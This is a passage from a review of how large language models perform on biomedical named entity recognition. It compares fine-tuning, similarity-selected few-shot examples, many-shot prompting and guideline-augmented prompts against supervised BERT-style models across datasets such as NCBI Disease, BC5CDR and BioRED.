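Most of the gap appears to come from differences in task-specific training, not the choice between BERT and a generative model. After fine-tuning, the generative models no longer trailed BERT, even though they still wrote their answers one token at a time. The 1,672 training sentences could teach them the task itself, including what each label means and how thorough to be. Added medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since so few sentences could not teach a model much medicine, and models with specialist medical training had no consistent advantage over general ones.

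But the comparison probably exaggerates how much training adds. The prompt listed 109 label names with no definitions or examples, and some of them, such as "execute" and "PN-None-patient", would puzzle a doctor. A better prompt would surely have scored higher than 0.337. Han and colleagues also warn that the two conditions used different output settings. And because fine-tuning teaches the format, the label meanings and the boundaries together, the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

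Peng and colleagues separated some of these effects. They used four sets of clinical notes, trained a model on three and tested it on the fourth, rotating through all four. For GatorTronLlama, a clinical model with 8 billion parameters, the average F1 for finding clinical terms rose in steps:

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 0.016 |
| Three other datasets | 0.360 |
| Three other datasets and 5 samples from the target dataset | 0.735 |
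| Three other datasets and 20 samples from the target dataset | 0.781 |

The model could learn from the other datasets how to extract and format terms, but not the target dataset's own labels and rules. Training on five samples from the target dataset more than doubled the score. The paper calls this "few-shot" learning, but it was fine-tuning, not prompting. After training on about a fifth of the data, the models scored within 0.005 of their results with all of it.

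Peng and colleagues also found that fully trained generative models had a slight advantage over BERT-style models. The best generative model averaged 0.898 for finding clinical terms, compared with 0.895 for the best BERT-style model. For relations, the scores were 0.898 and 0.866.

### Which examples to show, and how many

Putting a few fixed or random labelled examples in the prompt usually helps only a little. In Hou and colleagues' tests, five examples raised GPT-5's average score across ten biomedical datasets from 0.477 to 0.502. In *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (2025), which extracted terms related to substance use, three examples improved F1 by less than 4%, and moving to five lowered it by 1–2%. Neither change was statistically significant.

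Prompting works better when the labelled examples resemble the text being labelled. Ge, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving few-shot named entity recognition for large language models*, tested GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B on five datasets. For each passage, software picked the labelled examples that shared the most distinctive words with it. Compared with random examples, this raised F1 by an average of 8.8 points with five examples in the prompt and 6.3 points with ten. Going from 10 to 20 examples raised GPT-4's score by 1.6 points and lowered Llama 3's by about 1.5. Xi and colleagues also found that similar examples helped GPT-4o with rare diseases, raising its F1 from 0.702 to 0.776, whereas random ones did not reliably help. Chen and colleagues, however, saw no benefit from similar examples for identifying names or relations.

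Llama 3 did nearly as well when the software chose examples from 100 to 200 labelled texts as when it chose from the full training sets. But scores were still low on some datasets. On NCBI Disease, the three models averaged only 0.567 even with 20 well-chosen examples, while a supervised model reaches 0.909.

Adding medical information to the prompt helped much less than adding relevant examples. When Ge and colleagues added background from a medical terminology database, scores rose on some datasets and fell on others. Xi and colleagues added definitions of rare diseases, which improved only 13 of the 48 scores they checked, mostly by small amounts. Both results suggest that the models already contained most of the medical information but lacked the annotators' rules.

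Much longer prompts may give results closer to those of training. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) put up to 500 labelled examples in the prompt, and nearly all their models matched or beat a BERT model trained on the full dataset. The texts were news stories, social media posts, and queries about films and restaurants. The result may not carry over to medicine, because a prompted model probably has less to learn about labelling people and places than about telling a sign from a symptom.

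### Giving the model the annotators' rulebook

Human annotators learn a dataset's conventions from written guidelines, which can also go in a model's prompt. Kon Woo Kim and colleagues compared a short prompt with one that included the full guidelines. They then had the model label ten documents, find its most common type of error and add a rule to prevent it, and they repeated this until its score stopped improving. The table gives GPT-5's exact-match F1 on about 100 other documents from each dataset.

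| Dataset | Short prompt | Full guidelines | Guidelines with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Chemicals and diseases (BC5CDR) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Six types of biomedical term (BioRED) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The guidelines helped most on NCBI Disease, where they raised GPT-5's score by 27 points. This gain shows how much of its initial shortfall came from not having the guidelines. GPT-5's score is not comparable with the supervised model's, because GPT-5 had the harder task of also sorting each name into one of four categories, such as a specific disease or a class of diseases.

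The guidelines also helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek on all three datasets, but small models mostly could not use them. In a pilot test, Llama 3 8B fell from 0.10 to 0.07, and Gemma 3 27B rose only from 0.21 to 0.26.

The added rules could cause new mistakes. After missing "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature" in a description of a family, GPT-5 wrote a rule for lists of clinical features. It then found all three terms, but it also began to mark "copper accumulation", which the annotators had left unmarked, in a description of another disease. For GPT-5, the gain from the added rules was statistically significant only on BioRED.

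Written rules may also leave out labelling habits that a classifier can learn. Trained annotators agreed about 87.5% of the time on NCBI Disease, which is lower than the supervised model's F1 of 0.909 against the final labels. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and the final labels should be more consistent than any one annotator's. Still, the model's close match to the final labels suggests that it learned some regularities that the guidelines do not spell out.

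Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guideline-Augmented Multi-Agent Framework for Schema-as-Code Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, had models write the rules themselves from labelled training sentences. Removing the rules lowered scores by 1.5 to 3.2 points across three datasets and two models. This drop overstates the rules' value for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On NCBI Disease, it scored 82.3 with the full system and 79.1 without the rules, but between 81.7 and 82.3 with three simpler methods that never used them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro benefited more from the system, scoring 77.7 compared with 70.5 for the best simpler method, though the rules accounted for only about two of those seven points.

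Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.3 on this dataset, well above the 69.1 that GPT-5 reached with five fixed examples but about nine points below the supervised model. The prompts also differed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

### Where training adds little, and what is still untested

On some tasks, prompting matches or beats training on labelled examples. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2026) asked models to find relations within single sentences. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.89 with one example in the prompt, while the best fine-tuned BERT-style model scored 0.63. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well with 50 examples in the prompt (0.79) as after fine-tuning (0.78). The BERT-style models' low scores suggest that the training examples were too few or too inconsistent to learn from. These relations may also have needed little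 explanation.

The evidence on the causes of the gap comes largely from open or older models. Han's and Mraz's groups tested only open models. The closed models fine-tuned in these studies, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0, are now old. Training might add much less to a stronger model that can apply a long rulebook reliably.

None of these studies gave a leading closed model of late 2026 both the full guidelines and hundreds of well-chosen medical examples, then compared it with a supervised classifier on the same test set. Such a test would also need new documents, because NCBI Disease has been public since 2014 and its labels may have been in a recent model's training data. A high score could therefore partly reflect memorization.
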